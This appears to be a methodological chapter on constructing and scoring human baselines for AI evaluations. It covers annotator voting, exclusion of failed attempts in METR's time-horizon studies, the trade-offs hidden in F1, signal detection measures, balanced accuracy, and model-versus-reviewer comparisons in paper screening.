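If each annotator independently flags a sentence with probability *p*, a majority of three flags it with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Voting therefore makes a flag less likely when *p* is below one half and more likely when *p* is above it. In the example, voting removes most of the false alarms because two people rarely make the same one. It also removes some correct flags, because most annotators miss most of the errors. If each annotator noticed 60% of the errors, voting would raise recall to 64.8%.

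The vote and the union have almost the same F1, but they would lead to opposite conclusions about a model. A model that finds 60 of the 100 errors and raises 60 false alarms has a recall of 60% and a precision of 50%. Its recall is higher than the majority vote's and its precision is lower, while the reverse is true when it is compared with the union. The right choice depends on how people would do the work. The union fits three proofreaders who each send their corrections to the author, and the vote fits a committee that acts only on problems that two members have reported.

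### When people make the same mistakes

Annotators' mistakes are rarely independent, because some items are hard for nearly everyone. Suppose that three annotators each get 90% of one half of the two-choice questions right but only 30% of the other half, which contains misleading questions. Each annotator averages 60%, but the majority vote scores 59.4%, because voting makes the wrong answer more likely on the misleading questions. Taking the best answer per item scores 82.8%, compared with 93.6% if each annotator had an independent 60% chance of being right on every item.

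Shared blind spots also reduce the benefit of pooling when people look for errors. Suppose three annotators each notice 70% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and there are equally many of both. Each finds 40% on average, the majority finds 40.6%, and the union finds 62.2%. For independent annotators who each find 40%, the majority would find 35.2% and the union 78.4%. Similarly, if an odd but correct sentence misleads everyone, a vote won't remove the false alarm.

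Researchers can check whether annotators tend to miss the same errors by counting the errors that all three missed. If the annotators were independent, all three would miss 21.6% of the errors, compared with 37.8% in the example with subtle errors. If annotators missed exactly the same errors and raised the same false alarms, every rule for combining their answers would give the same score, and paying for more annotators would add nothing.

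### A "best" human made up of several people

*SEER* (Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost, 2025) tested whether models can find the exact words in a text that express emotion. Two trained students made the reference labels together. Three crowdworkers from Prolific then marked each of 200 single sentences and 200 passages of five sentences. The human results have two rows. "Average" is the mean score over all annotators, and "Best" takes, for each text, the score of the annotator who came closest to the reference labels.

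| F1-based score | Single sentences | Five-sentence passages |
|---|---|---|
| People, "Average" | 0.458 | 0.297 |
| People, "Best" | 0.672 | 0.506 |
| Best model, marking the words in the text | 0.579 | 0.388 |
| Best model, listing the words | 0.673 | 0.410 |

The best of the 14 open-weight models beats the average person on both kinds of text. When it marks words in the text, as people did, it scores well below the "Best" row on both. That row can use a different person for each text, so it doesn't show that any single crowdworker did this well. Sampath and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the passages that a crowdworker outperforms the models on longer texts.

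The crowdworkers varied in quality, so the best single worker would probably score above the average. Each group of three marked 20 texts, and reporting the score of the best person in each group would have shown how far above. The models' scores are averages over five runs. Choosing each model's best run for every text instead would have given it an advantage similar to the one people got.

The answer format also affects the comparison. The only model score above "Best" (0.673 against 0.672) comes from the listing format, which people didn't try. In the marking format, people only had to highlight words with a mouse, while models had to copy the whole text and add markers, and any change to the wording earned a score of zero. The lower model scores in that format may partly reflect copying errors.

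### Five astronomers and fifteen alerts

*AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses alerts from a telescope survey, each triggered when something in the sky appears to have changed. Participants see three small images and some measurements, then decide whether the cause is a supernova, an active galactic nucleus (the bright centre of a galaxy), a variable star, an asteroid or a false signal. Five astronomers independently classified the same 15 alerts and got 7, 6, 5, 3 and 2 right.

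The average attempt scored 30.67%, counting "don't know" as wrong, and the best expert scored 46.67%. For the majority vote, Chen and colleagues required at least three of the five astronomers to choose the same class. The majority vote was right on four of the 15 alerts, or 26.67%. On seven alerts no class got three votes, and all seven were counted as wrong.

The vote's low score depends heavily on how the researchers treated split votes. Guessing at random among the five classes on those seven alerts would have added 1.4 right answers on average and raised the score to 36%, above the average attempt's score. A real team would probably do better than guess, for example by discussing the alert or letting its most senior member decide. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the majority score as a lower bound on what the experts could do together.

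On the other four alerts, most of the astronomers chose the same class, which differed from the reference label. They may have shared a misconception, or the labels may be wrong. Because there are only 15 alerts, a blind review of those four could change the human score considerably.

The best expert's score may also be high partly by chance. If all five astronomers had a true accuracy of 30.67%, the highest of their five scores would still average about 45%. Their experience ranged from three years to more than twenty, so they may well differ in skill, but these scores are weak evidence that they do.

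The choice of rule changes how several models compare with people. On the same 15 alerts, three models scored 40%, which is above the average attempt and the majority vote but below the best expert. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, when allowed to reason before answering, scored 53.33% and beat every version of the human score. The main results table lists the average attempt as "Ensemble Human Expert", which readers could easily mistake for a vote.

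Scoring also requires a rule for abstentions. The astronomers answered "don't know" in eight of their 75 attempts, while the models always had to choose a class. Leaving those eight out raises the average from 30.67% to 34.33%. The lower figure is fairer for comparison with models that must answer, although an astronomer forced to guess would sometimes have been right. Being able to abstain is an advantage when a wrong classification would waste expensive telescope time, and neither figure measures that advantage well.

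Chen and colleagues published each astronomer's score, so readers can check calculations like these. Declerck and colleagues go further and recommend publishing every individual answer, so that others can recalculate the human score under a different rule and see how far apart the best and worst annotators were.

### Dropping annotators after the data are in

Researchers often remove some annotators before combining the others' answers. Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues (2025) did this in *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures*, a benchmark of 18 Russian-language tasks with images, audio and video. They mixed in control tasks with known answers, and wrong answers to these lowered an annotator's skill rating. Afterwards, they dropped people who kept making mistakes and whose answers didn't match the majority vote.

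Answers clicked at random reveal nothing about human ability, and disagreement with everyone else is one of the few signs of carelessness that a researcher can see. But disagreement can also come from an unusual reading of an ambiguous question, or from knowing better than the majority. An astronomer who matched the reference labels on the four alerts where most colleagues didn't would look less reliable if judged by agreement. Chervyakov and colleagues reduced the risk of misjudging such people by also considering repeated mistakes.

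Excluding people for low scores raises the average of those who remain, even when everyone is equally able. Suppose many annotators each answer 20 questions and have a 60% chance of getting any one right. If the researchers drop the lower-scoring half, the others average about 69%, and the nine extra points come entirely from luck.

Dropping people who disagree with the majority also raises inter-annotator agreement, so researchers shouldn't then cite that agreement as evidence of good labels. It usually changes a majority-vote score less than it changes an average score, because the people removed had mostly been outvoted anyway. Chervyakov and colleagues combined their annotators' answers, so the effect on their baselines may be small. However, they say they based both the screening and the human score on control tasks. If these were the same tasks, they removed people for mistakes that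 the baseline was supposed to count.

The safest approach is to set the rule for excluding people before seeing any answers, base it on separate questions with undisputed answers, and report the human score with and without the excluded people. The same applies to removing items on which people disagree, as in the analysis of unanimous votes on GLUE.

### Timing only the successful attempts

Excluding failures matters even more when the baseline is a time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. Most of the paper's authors worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, and most of the tasks involve software.

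Kwa and colleagues collected about 460 attempts by professionals at their main set of 97 tasks. They used the 286 successful attempts and left out failures and attempts with other problems, such as forbidden AI use. They combined the successful completion times with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* values together and takes the *n*th root. For tasks that nobody had completed under the proper conditions, they estimated the time by hand.

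They left out failures for a practical and a principled reason. Working out how each task's success rate rises with time would have taken far more attempts than they could collect. Many people also seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. The pay scheme even encouraged people to guess quickly or give up on a task so they could move on to one where they expected to earn more.

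Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that averaging only the successful times makes tasks look shorter than they are and therefore underestimates the models. Suppose two people finish a task in one and four hours, and two others give up after eight. The geometric mean of the successful times is two hours. If the others would have needed at least eight hours each, the geometric mean for all four people is at least four hours, since (1 × 4 × 8 × 8)^(1/4) = 4. A model that can do this task then gets credit for a two-hour task instead of one that takes at least four hours.

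The bias is probably largest for long tasks, where people often succeeded less than half the time. *ARC-AGI-3* also counts only the people who finished, but its baseline is a number of actions rather than a time. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* adds that different engineers seem to have succeeded on different METR tasks, so each task's time describes whoever happened to do well on it, much like the "Best" row in SEER.

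When Kwa and colleagues counted failures and calculated a time horizon for people the same way as for models, they got only about 1.5 hours, although people could be paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because of the pay scheme. Still, the result depends heavily on how failures are treated, since the same people would have a horizon of eight hours if one assumed that a person given eight hours can do eight-hour tasks.

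In a later note on the method's limits, METR (2026) confirms that treating a failed attempt as a sign that the task takes longer would increase the measured task lengths. Using an ordinary mean of the successful times would also raise the averages, by about 25%. The average in the example above would be 2.5 hours instead of two. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because a few very slow attempts affect it less and because it predicts models' success better.

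Other features of the baselines may make the times too long. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR paid people by the hour, had only about three successful attempts per task, and used people who knew little about the particular problem. METR also paid bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus, so Witkin argues that most people still earned more by working slowly.

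Some data support the objection about context. On four issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR still uses the geometric mean of successful times in its current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warns that these times probably overstate how long an expert needs. But timing newcomers isn't an error in the way that counting only successes is, because it measures how long the work takes someone without that context. METR recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer.

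The two biases push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. They could also affect the trend over time, which METR considers more important than any single model's horizon. If ignoring failures shortens the time estimates for long tasks most, models have been improving faster than the graph shows. Witkin argues that they have been improving more slowly, because specialists might speed up long tasks much more than short ones. The existing data can't show which is right, particularly since METR says most of its longer tasks have no human baseline. Timing specialists and newcomers on the same long tasks, for a fixed fee, would test both claims.

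Researchers can also avoid the problem by fixing the time and measuring the quality of the work. Kwa and colleagues did this for seven research tasks from RE-Bench, on which people had eight hours to get the best score they could. They used the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours as the threshold for success. This average includes weak results, so researchers don't have to decide what to infer about a task's length from a failed attempt. However, it still excludes people who stopped early, and participants could use AI tools, which may have raised the human scores.

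## What the F1 score combines and what it leaves out

Many baselines for finding errors or marking names reduce the comparison to two F1 scores, one for people and one for a model. Suppose a text contains 90 real errors. A person reports 60 items and a model reports 135.

| | Errors found | False alarms | Errors missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 54 | 6 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
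| Model | 81 | 54 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The person and the model have the same F1 score, although the person misses four times as many errors and the model raises nine times as many false alarms.

### Where the formula comes from

As the harmonic mean of precision (*P*) and recall (*R*), F1 is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. That sum is

1/*P* + 1/*R* = (TP + FP)/TP + (TP + FN)/TP = (2TP + FP + FN)/TP.

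Dividing 2 by this sum gives F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). For the person this is 108/150, and for the model 162/225.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The usual argument for using the harmonic mean is that it lies closer to the smaller of the two numbers. If a text has 90 errors and someone reports just one of them, with no false alarms, their precision is 1 and their recall is 0.01. The ordinary average is 0.51, but F1 is 0.02.

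*A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces the measure to C. J. van Rijsbergen's 1979 textbook on document search. Van Rijsbergen assumed that the more precision users have given up for recall, the less willing they are to give up more. The harmonic mean fits this assumption, but so does the geometric mean, so Christen and colleagues consider the choice of the harmonic mean arbitrary.

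Many pairs of precision and recall produce the same F1. With 90 real errors, all of these results have an F1 of 0.72:

| Errors found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 63 | 22 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 72 | 38 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 81 | 54 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 90 | 70 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

A reader who knows only that F1 is 0.72 can't tell whether the annotator missed 36 errors or none.

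### How many false alarms a miss is worth

The model misses 27 fewer errors than the person but raises 48 more false alarms, so it is preferable only if a miss is more than 48/27, or about 1.8, times as bad as a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the person does better, with 42 mistakes against the model's 63. Counting each miss as five false alarms gives weighted totals of 186 for the person and 99 for the model.

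F1 determines how many false alarms count as much as one miss, although few papers mention this. Each row of the table above has nine more correct finds and 16 more false alarms than the row before it, but the same F1. At this F1, one miss therefore counts as much as 16/9, or about 1.8, false alarms. For a fixed number of real errors, the general figure is 2/F1 − 1, which is 3 when F1 is 0.5 and about 1.2 when F1 is 0.9. This variation is hard to justify, because an overlooked error does the same damage whether the annotators are good or bad.

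Christen and colleagues make a related objection by rewriting F1 as an ordinary weighted average, *wR* + (1 − *w*)*P*, where *w* = *P*/(*P* + *R*). Recall then has a weight of 0.6 for the person and 0.4 for the model, so the two scores make different assumptions about how much recall matters. They compare this to measuring with an elastic ruler. The objection depends on reading F1 as a weighted average, which is optional, but the changing penalty for a miss is a problem however F1 is read.

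Researchers who know which mistake is worse can use the general version,

Fβ = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*) = (1 + β²)TP / [(1 + β²)TP + FP + β²FN].

Values of β above 1 give more weight to recall, and values below 1 give more weight to precision. The person has an F0.5 of 0.818 and an F2 of 0.643, while the model has an F0.5 of 0.643 and an F2 of 0.818, so which of them scores higher depends on β. Researchers should therefore choose β before they see the results and explain their choice.

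The same tie occurs in real data. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2025), in *SESR-Eval*, tested whether models can screen papers for systematic reviews, which summarise all the research on a question. The models read the titles and abstracts of 34,528 papers from 24 software engineering reviews and decided which to keep. The original reviewers had kept 12% of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its smaller GPT-4.1 mini both had an F1 of 0.50, but GPT-4o had a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.66, while GPT-4.1 mini had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.43.

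These rates imply that GPT-4o kept nearly 1,000 more relevant papers than GPT-4.1 mini and about 3,000 more irrelevant ones. Huotala and colleagues cite an average of 86 seconds for an expert to screen a paper, so reviewers would spend a little over four minutes checking irrelevant papers for each extra relevant one. Most reviewers would probably accept that, because they can discard an irrelevant paper later but may never learn of a relevant one they missed. GPT-4o is clearly better for this purpose, but the F1 scores don't show it.

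### When errors become rarer

Precision depends on how common errors are, even if the annotator's skill stays the same. If π is the prevalence and *S* is specificity,

precision = *R*π / [*R*π + (1 − *S*)(1 − π)].

If recall and specificity are both 0.9, precision is 0.90 when half of the items contain an error and 0.32 when 5% do, so F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.47.

A change in the prevalence of errors can also reverse which of the two has the higher F1 score. Suppose the text in the example has 900 sentences, and each of the 90 errors is in a different sentence. The person then wrongly flags 6 of the 810 correct sentences (0.7%), and the model wrongly flags 54 (6.7%). If both kept the same recall and specificity on other texts, their F1 scores would be as follows.

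| Sentences with an error | Person's F1 | Model's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2% | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Researchers often add extra errors to a test set because collecting rare errors is expensive. In this example, the model would look far better than the person on a test set where half the sentences contain an error, but the person has the higher F1 on a text with few errors. Readers can use the formula to estimate precision at the prevalence they expect, but the result is only approximate because people may pay less attention when errors are rare.

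Prevalence also makes F1 scores from different test sets hard to compare. In one of the reviews that Huotala and colleagues used, the original reviewers had kept about 1% of the papers. The models' precision on that review was 0.03 and their F1 was 0.07. On another review, where 62% of the papers were kept, their F1 was 0.83. The models' accuracy was similar on both, at 0.80 and 0.78.

When prevalence is high, even a useless strategy gets a good F1. Someone who flags every item has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence π, so their F1 is 2π/(1 + π). This F1 is 0.67 on a balanced test set and 0.33 when 20% of items belong to the class. In the review that kept 62% of papers, keeping every paper would score 0.77, which makes the models' 0.83 much less impressive.

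Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, gives an example from software that labels words as nouns or verbs. "Water" is a noun about 90% of the time. A program that always labels it a noun has a recall of 100% and a precision of 90%, so its F1 for nouns is 0.947. A program that correctly labels 90% of the nouns and 90% of the verbs would score slightly lower, at 0.942, even though it can tell nouns from verbs. Powers reports that developers commonly raised their F-scores by making programs guess this way.

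### Averages that change the winner

F1 also depends on how researchers average across groups. *Statistical Topic Models for Multi-Label Document Classification* (2011) describes the two standard methods. Micro-averaging adds up the counts from all groups and calculates one F1, so large groups have more influence. Macro-averaging calculates F1 for each group and takes the mean, so every group has equal influence.

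Suppose 80 of the 90 errors concern wording and ten concern facts.

| | Wording errors | Factual errors | Micro-average | Macro-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 46 found in 50 reports, F1 0.71 | 8 found in 10 reports, F1 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Model | 77 found in 115 reports, F1 0.79 | 4 found in 20 reports, F1 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

The macro-average reveals that something is wrong with the model, but the separate scores show what it is.

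In Huotala and colleagues' study, two models changed order when F1 was averaged over reviews instead of calculated over all papers together. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.50 over all papers and the smaller GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.31, but their averages over reviews were 0.41 and 0.45. Ministral 8B, a small model that kept nearly every paper, rose from 0.22 to 0.44, level with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Averaging over reviews gives more weight to small reviews in which most papers were relevant, including two in which all were. Huotala and colleagues recommend this average to researchers who want to know what to expect on a single review, but it raises the score of a model that keeps everything.

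"Macro F1" has two meanings. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that some researchers average the F1 scores of each class, while others average precision and recall across classes and calculate F1 from those averages. The two methods can give scores that differ by as much as 0.5, and they can rank the same systems differently.

The choice matters for human baselines because people often flag very different amounts. Suppose a second person checks the text with 90 errors and makes 300 reports, 60 of them correct. This person has an F1 of 0.31. Together with the first person's 0.72, there are three possible human scores:

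- 0.42, from adding up both people's counts. The person who flags more has more influence.
- 0.51, from averaging the two F1 scores.
- 0.59, from averaging precision and recall and then calculating F1.

A model with an F1 of 0.55 would be above or below the human baseline depending on how the F1 scores were combined, and papers often don't name the method. *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* informally surveyed dozens of articles and found that most didn't say how they had combined F1 across several rounds of testing. Publishing each person's precision and recall avoids the problem.

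### Ability and willingness to flag

The person and the model in the example might differ in how well they recognise errors, or only in how much evidence they require before reporting one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these explanations. It assumes that each item gives the observer some evidence of an error, and that the observer flags the item if this evidence exceeds a threshold. Items with an error give more evidence on average than items without one, but the two ranges overlap.

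The theory describes an observer with two numbers. Sensitivity, written *d*′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. (Sensitivity here means the ability to tell the groups apart, whereas in medicine the word means recall.) Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas,

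*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)],

where *H* is recall, *FA* is the share of correct items wrongly flagged, and *z* is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A positive *c* means that the observer is reluctant to flag.

| | *H* | *FA* | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.60 | 0.007 | 2.69 | 1.09 |
| Model | 0.90 | 0.067 | 2.78 | 0.11 |

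The person and the model can tell errors from correct sentences about equally well, but the model flags sentences more readily. If the person lowered their threshold until they raised 54 false alarms, as the model did, the theory predicts that they would find about 79 errors, compared with the model's 81. An editor could probably get most of this improvement by asking the person to report doubtful cases too.

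Models with similar overall accuracy can make opposite kinds of errors. Dong and colleagues tested whether Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini could tell when a request required an outside tool. Their balanced accuracies (the average of recall and specificity) were 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most requests, including many that didn't need it. On another test, two releases of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model leaned in opposite directions, so size alone doesn't determine which way a model leans. A new version can therefore gain or lose F1 just because it flags more cases as positive.

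The wording of a question can make answers look cautious. When Dong and colleagues reversed their questions so that "No" meant acting, they found that four of the 16 models they tested were biased mainly towards the word "No" and had little reluctance to act. Reversing half of the questions would reveal the same bias in human annotators.

Telling a model how common the target is also changes how readily it flags items. An ideal observer would adjust its odds by exactly as much as the stated prevalence changes. Laubrock (2026) found in *Represented but misread* that language models adjusted too little before the training that turns them into assistants, and most adjusted too much after it. If researchers tell only the annotators or only the model how many errors to expect, they may create a difference in recall unrelated to ability.

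These calculations are approximate because the formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for both groups of items. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models on factual questions over 168,000 trials and found unequal variation in all of them. When the variation is unequal, *d*′ changes somewhat with the threshold, so the gap between 2.69 and 2.78 is not evidence of a difference in sensitivity. Cacioli also found that temperature, a setting for how random a model's output is, changed both sensitivity and the criterion, so adjusting it is a poor way to change only a model's willingness to flag.

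Researchers can also remove willingness to flag from the comparison by showing two items and asking which one belongs to the class. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people and models one answer by a person and one by an AI, and asked them to pick the AI's. People had a *d*′ of 1.36 on GPT-4's texts, and GPT-4 had 0.79. On GPT-5's texts, people had 0.77 and GPT-5 had 2.09. The criterion in this design measures only a preference for the first or second answer, which GPT-4 had and GPT-5 didn't. The design suits questions about ability, but it can't show how many false alarms someone would raise in ordinary work.

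### A point and a curve

A person who marks errors once produces one pair of precision and recall values, while a model that rates every item can produce many, because researchers can flag all items above any rating they choose. Plotting these pairs gives a precision-recall curve. Plotting recall against the share of correct items wrongly flagged gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

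Huotala and colleagues asked their models for a rating from 1 to 7 as well as a yes or no. As the minimum rating counted as a yes rose from 1 to 7, average recall across all nine models fell from 1.00 to 0.23, and average precision rose from 0.12 to 0.50. They wanted a recall above 0.95 with a precision of about 0.50, but no cutoff achieved both. The models' yes-or-no answers corresponded to a cutoff in the middle of the scale, which is poorly suited to reviewers who want to miss almost nothing.

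A fair comparison sets the model's cutoff to match the person's recall and then compares precision, or matches precision and compares recall. If the assumptions of signal detection theory hold in the example, the model would raise about five false alarms at the person's recall of 60%, compared with the person's six. Its precision would be 92%, compared with the person's 90%, so the large differences in the original table disappear.

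*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) applies this idea to software that detects waves in satellite images. It fixes a minimum recall and reports precision at the prevalence of waves expected in real use. Moving the cutoff only trades missed waves for false alarms, or the reverse. Training the software on a wider variety of images without waves improved detection, raising precision by 0.045 at the same minimum recall.

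Researchers should choose the cutoff on separate items, since choosing it on the test items would favour the model. Changing the cutoff doesn't always give a useful trade-off between precision and recall. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) tested programs that predict when a moderator should step into an online discussion. A stricter cutoff barely improved a trained classifier's precision but quickly lowered its recall. If a product gives only yes-or-no answers and its users can't adjust the cutoff, the result at the default cutoff is the one that matters to them.

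People also choose different thresholds, which makes their average scores misleading. Suppose one doctor has a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, and another has 0.60 and 0.95. Both have a *d*′ of 1.90. Their recall and specificity both average 0.775, but a doctor with the same ability and a threshold in the middle would score about 0.83 on both. The averages therefore understate the ability of both doctors.

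In *Docs are ROCs*, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020) argue that this mistake, which also affects average F1 scores, consistently favours AI in medical studies. They recommend fitting a curve through the individual doctors' results, as researchers already do when combining studies of a diagnostic test. In a well-known study of skin cancer, the average of 22 dermatologists fell below the AI's curve, but only four of them did worse than that average. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated an area under the curve of 0.97 for the dermatologists, compared with 0.94 for the AI. This area is the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one.

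They read the dermatologists' results off a published graph, and their curve extends beyond the thresholds the dermatologists used. The difference between 0.97 and 0.94 is therefore weak evidence that the dermatologists were better, but it is enough to question a claim that the AI was better. Their method also takes the number of people into account. In a study of pneumonia, the AI had a significantly higher F1 than the average of four radiologists. The areas were 0.77 for the AI and 0.73 for the radiologists, but the radiologists' 95% confidence interval, 0.66 to 0.83, includes the AI's area.

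### Powers's criticisms and balanced accuracy

Powers lists seven faults of F1. It describes only one class, rewards guessing the more common class, averages badly, ignores true negatives and favours different systems than other measures do. It also isn't a share of any group of items. F1 divides the number of true positives by the average of the numbers of real and reported positives, which gives 54/75 for the person and 81/112.5 for the model, but no group of 75 or 112.5 items exists. The seventh fault is that 1 − F1 doesn't behave like a distance, which matters for clustering items but hardly for human baselines.

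F1's omission of true negatives matters most for baselines. Suppose the person and the model each make the same reports as before, but on a text with only 90 correct sentences instead of 810. Both still have an F1 of 0.72. But the model has flagged 54 of the 90 correct sentences, and its *d*′ is 1.03, compared with 1.75 for the person.

Powers recommends informedness, also known as Youden's *J*, which is recall + specificity − 1. The program that always labels "water" a noun gets 0, because it finds all the nouns and none of the verbs. The program that correctly labels 90% of the nouns and 90% of the verbs gets 0.8.

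Collot and colleagues defended the same idea in 2025 for choosing judges, meaning the people or models that decide whether an AI's answers break a rule. Suppose a share *x* of the answers really do. The judge then reports a share of

*y* = *Rx* + (1 − *S*)(1 − *x*).

If two AI systems differ by Δ*x* in how often they break the rule, the judge measures a difference of (*R* + *S* − 1)Δ*x*, which is *J* times the real one. A judge with a *J* of 0.5 would measure a ten-point difference as five points. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy, which is (*J* + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as *J*. Balanced accuracy doesn't change with prevalence as long as recall and specificity stay the same.

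They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that best ranked the AI systems in 75.2% of the choices, compared with 61.7% for the judge with the highest F1. The simulation probably exaggerates this gap because it drew each judge's recall and false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, which made half of the judges worse than guessing. A developer would normally notice that. The argument from the formula is stronger and doesn't depend on the simulation.

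Balanced accuracy suits that purpose, but it also sets how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm. The table below shows how many false alarms count as much as one miss under each measure.

| Measure | General rule | In the text with 900 sentences | Who scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | Person, 0.95 to 0.93 |
| F1 | 2/F1 − 1 | 1.8 | Neither |
| Balanced accuracy | Correct items divided by items with an error | 9 | Model, 0.92 to 0.80 |

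Powers, in *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015), explains that informedness by default treats getting all the positives wrong as being as bad as getting all the negatives wrong, so each mistake on the rarer class counts for more. That may be right for detecting a disease, but few writers would check nine false alarms to catch one typing error. In the text with only 90 correct sentences, one miss counts as much as one false alarm, and the person scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.65.

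The best argument for F1 applies to tasks where nobody can count the true negatives, because F1 doesn't use them. A search engine leaves out billions of irrelevant pages, and as Christen and colleagues explain, its score shouldn't change when it correctly ignores more of them. Finding errors in a text raises the same problem, because the number of true negatives depends on whether researchers count words or sentences. Under balanced accuracy, counting 15,000 correct words instead of 810 correct sentences makes one miss count as much as 167 false alarms, and raises the model's score from 0.92 to 0.95 even though its list of suspected errors is the same.

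Powers accepts that F1 is "not unreasonable" when only one class matters but insists that a better measure always exists. Christen and colleagues would allow F1 only when correct decisions about the other class are irrelevant. In a cancer test they are relevant, because healthy patients want to avoid needless treatment. Leaving out the true negatives is reasonable when the task is finding errors in a long text, but precision and recall leave them out too, so that is no reason to combine the two into one number.

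### What to report with F1

The most useful figures to publish are the numbers of correct reports, false alarms and misses for each person and for the model. Readers can calculate precision, recall and any version of F1 from these counts. If the items are countable, adding the number of true negatives lets readers also calculate specificity, balanced accuracy and *d*′.

Some further information depends on the study.

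- If the person and the model make different kinds of mistakes, the paper should say how many false alarms a miss must be worth for the model to be preferable. Readers can compare this number, 1.8 in the example, with their own costs.
- If the test set contains more errors than real work does, the paper should also give precision at the realistic prevalence.
- If the class is common, the F1 from flagging everything shows how much of a score requires no skill.
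- If the model gives ratings, a graph of its curve with each person as a separate point allows comparisons at the same recall or the same precision.

When researchers need a single number, for example so that software can choose among hundreds of settings automatically, they can decide how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm and minimise the weighted total of the two. They then have to state the weighting explicitly, whereas using F1 means accepting the one implicit in its formula.

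## Finding papers, flaws and bugs: what people miss and what models flag

Some jobs involve finding a few important items in a lot of material, such as the relevant papers among thousands of search results. In most published comparisons on such jobs, the best models miss fewer of these items than people do. People raise fewer false alarms than the models in some studies but not in others.

### Screening papers for medical reviews

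A systematic review starts with a database search that can return thousands of papers. Two people usually check each title and abstract, then read the full text of the papers that pass.

Cao, Sang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting is all you need*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on the full-text stage of ten medical reviews, using the reviews' own decisions as the reference labels. A short prompt only stated the task, while a detailed one made the model go through every inclusion criterion in turn.

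| | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the detailed prompt | 93.6% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 with a short prompt | 93.1% | 65.6% |
| Experienced reviewers | 92.4% | 75.1% |

Accuracy was almost the same for people and for GPT-4 with either prompt, but the share of relevant papers they missed differed. GPT-4 missed one in 40 with the detailed prompt and one in three with the short one, while people missed one in four. If only the short prompt had been tested, people would have appeared to find more relevant papers than GPT-4.

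When accuracy is similar, higher recall usually means more false alarms. By these averages, GPT-4 with the detailed prompt had lower specificity than the reviewers if more than about 5% of the full texts were relevant. The share was probably higher than that, since people have already discarded most of the irrelevant papers by this stage. The comparison is approximate because the model's averages cover ten reviews and the human averages apparently cover only five.

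Error rates also depended on the prompt, and small changes to it could reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. On one set of papers, GPT-4 had a recall of 94.5% and a specificity of 90.5% when the criteria came before the article. When the criteria came after the article, recall rose to 98% but specificity fell to 66.3%. Giving the model solved examples had a less predictable effect. In abstract screening, Cao and colleagues expected examples that were mostly rejections to make GPT-4 stricter, but its specificity was 69%, compared with 72% when most examples were acceptances.

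### otto-SR and an example with 10,000 papers

The same lead researcher later developed otto-SR, a system that automates several stages of a review. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), it screened 32,357 search results from five reviews. Graduate-level researchers working in pairs provided the human baseline, and the reference labels were the original reviewers' decisions after reading the full texts. The screening model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to the project's website, otto-SR (2025).

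otto-SR had a recall of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%. The pairs had a recall of 81.7% and a specificity of 98.1%. Suppose that both screen 10,000 papers, of which 200 are relevant.

| | Relevant papers found | Relevant papers missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 193 | 7 | 206 | 48% | 0.65 | 97.9% |
| Pairs of people | 163 | 37 | 186 | 47% | 0.59 | 97.8% |

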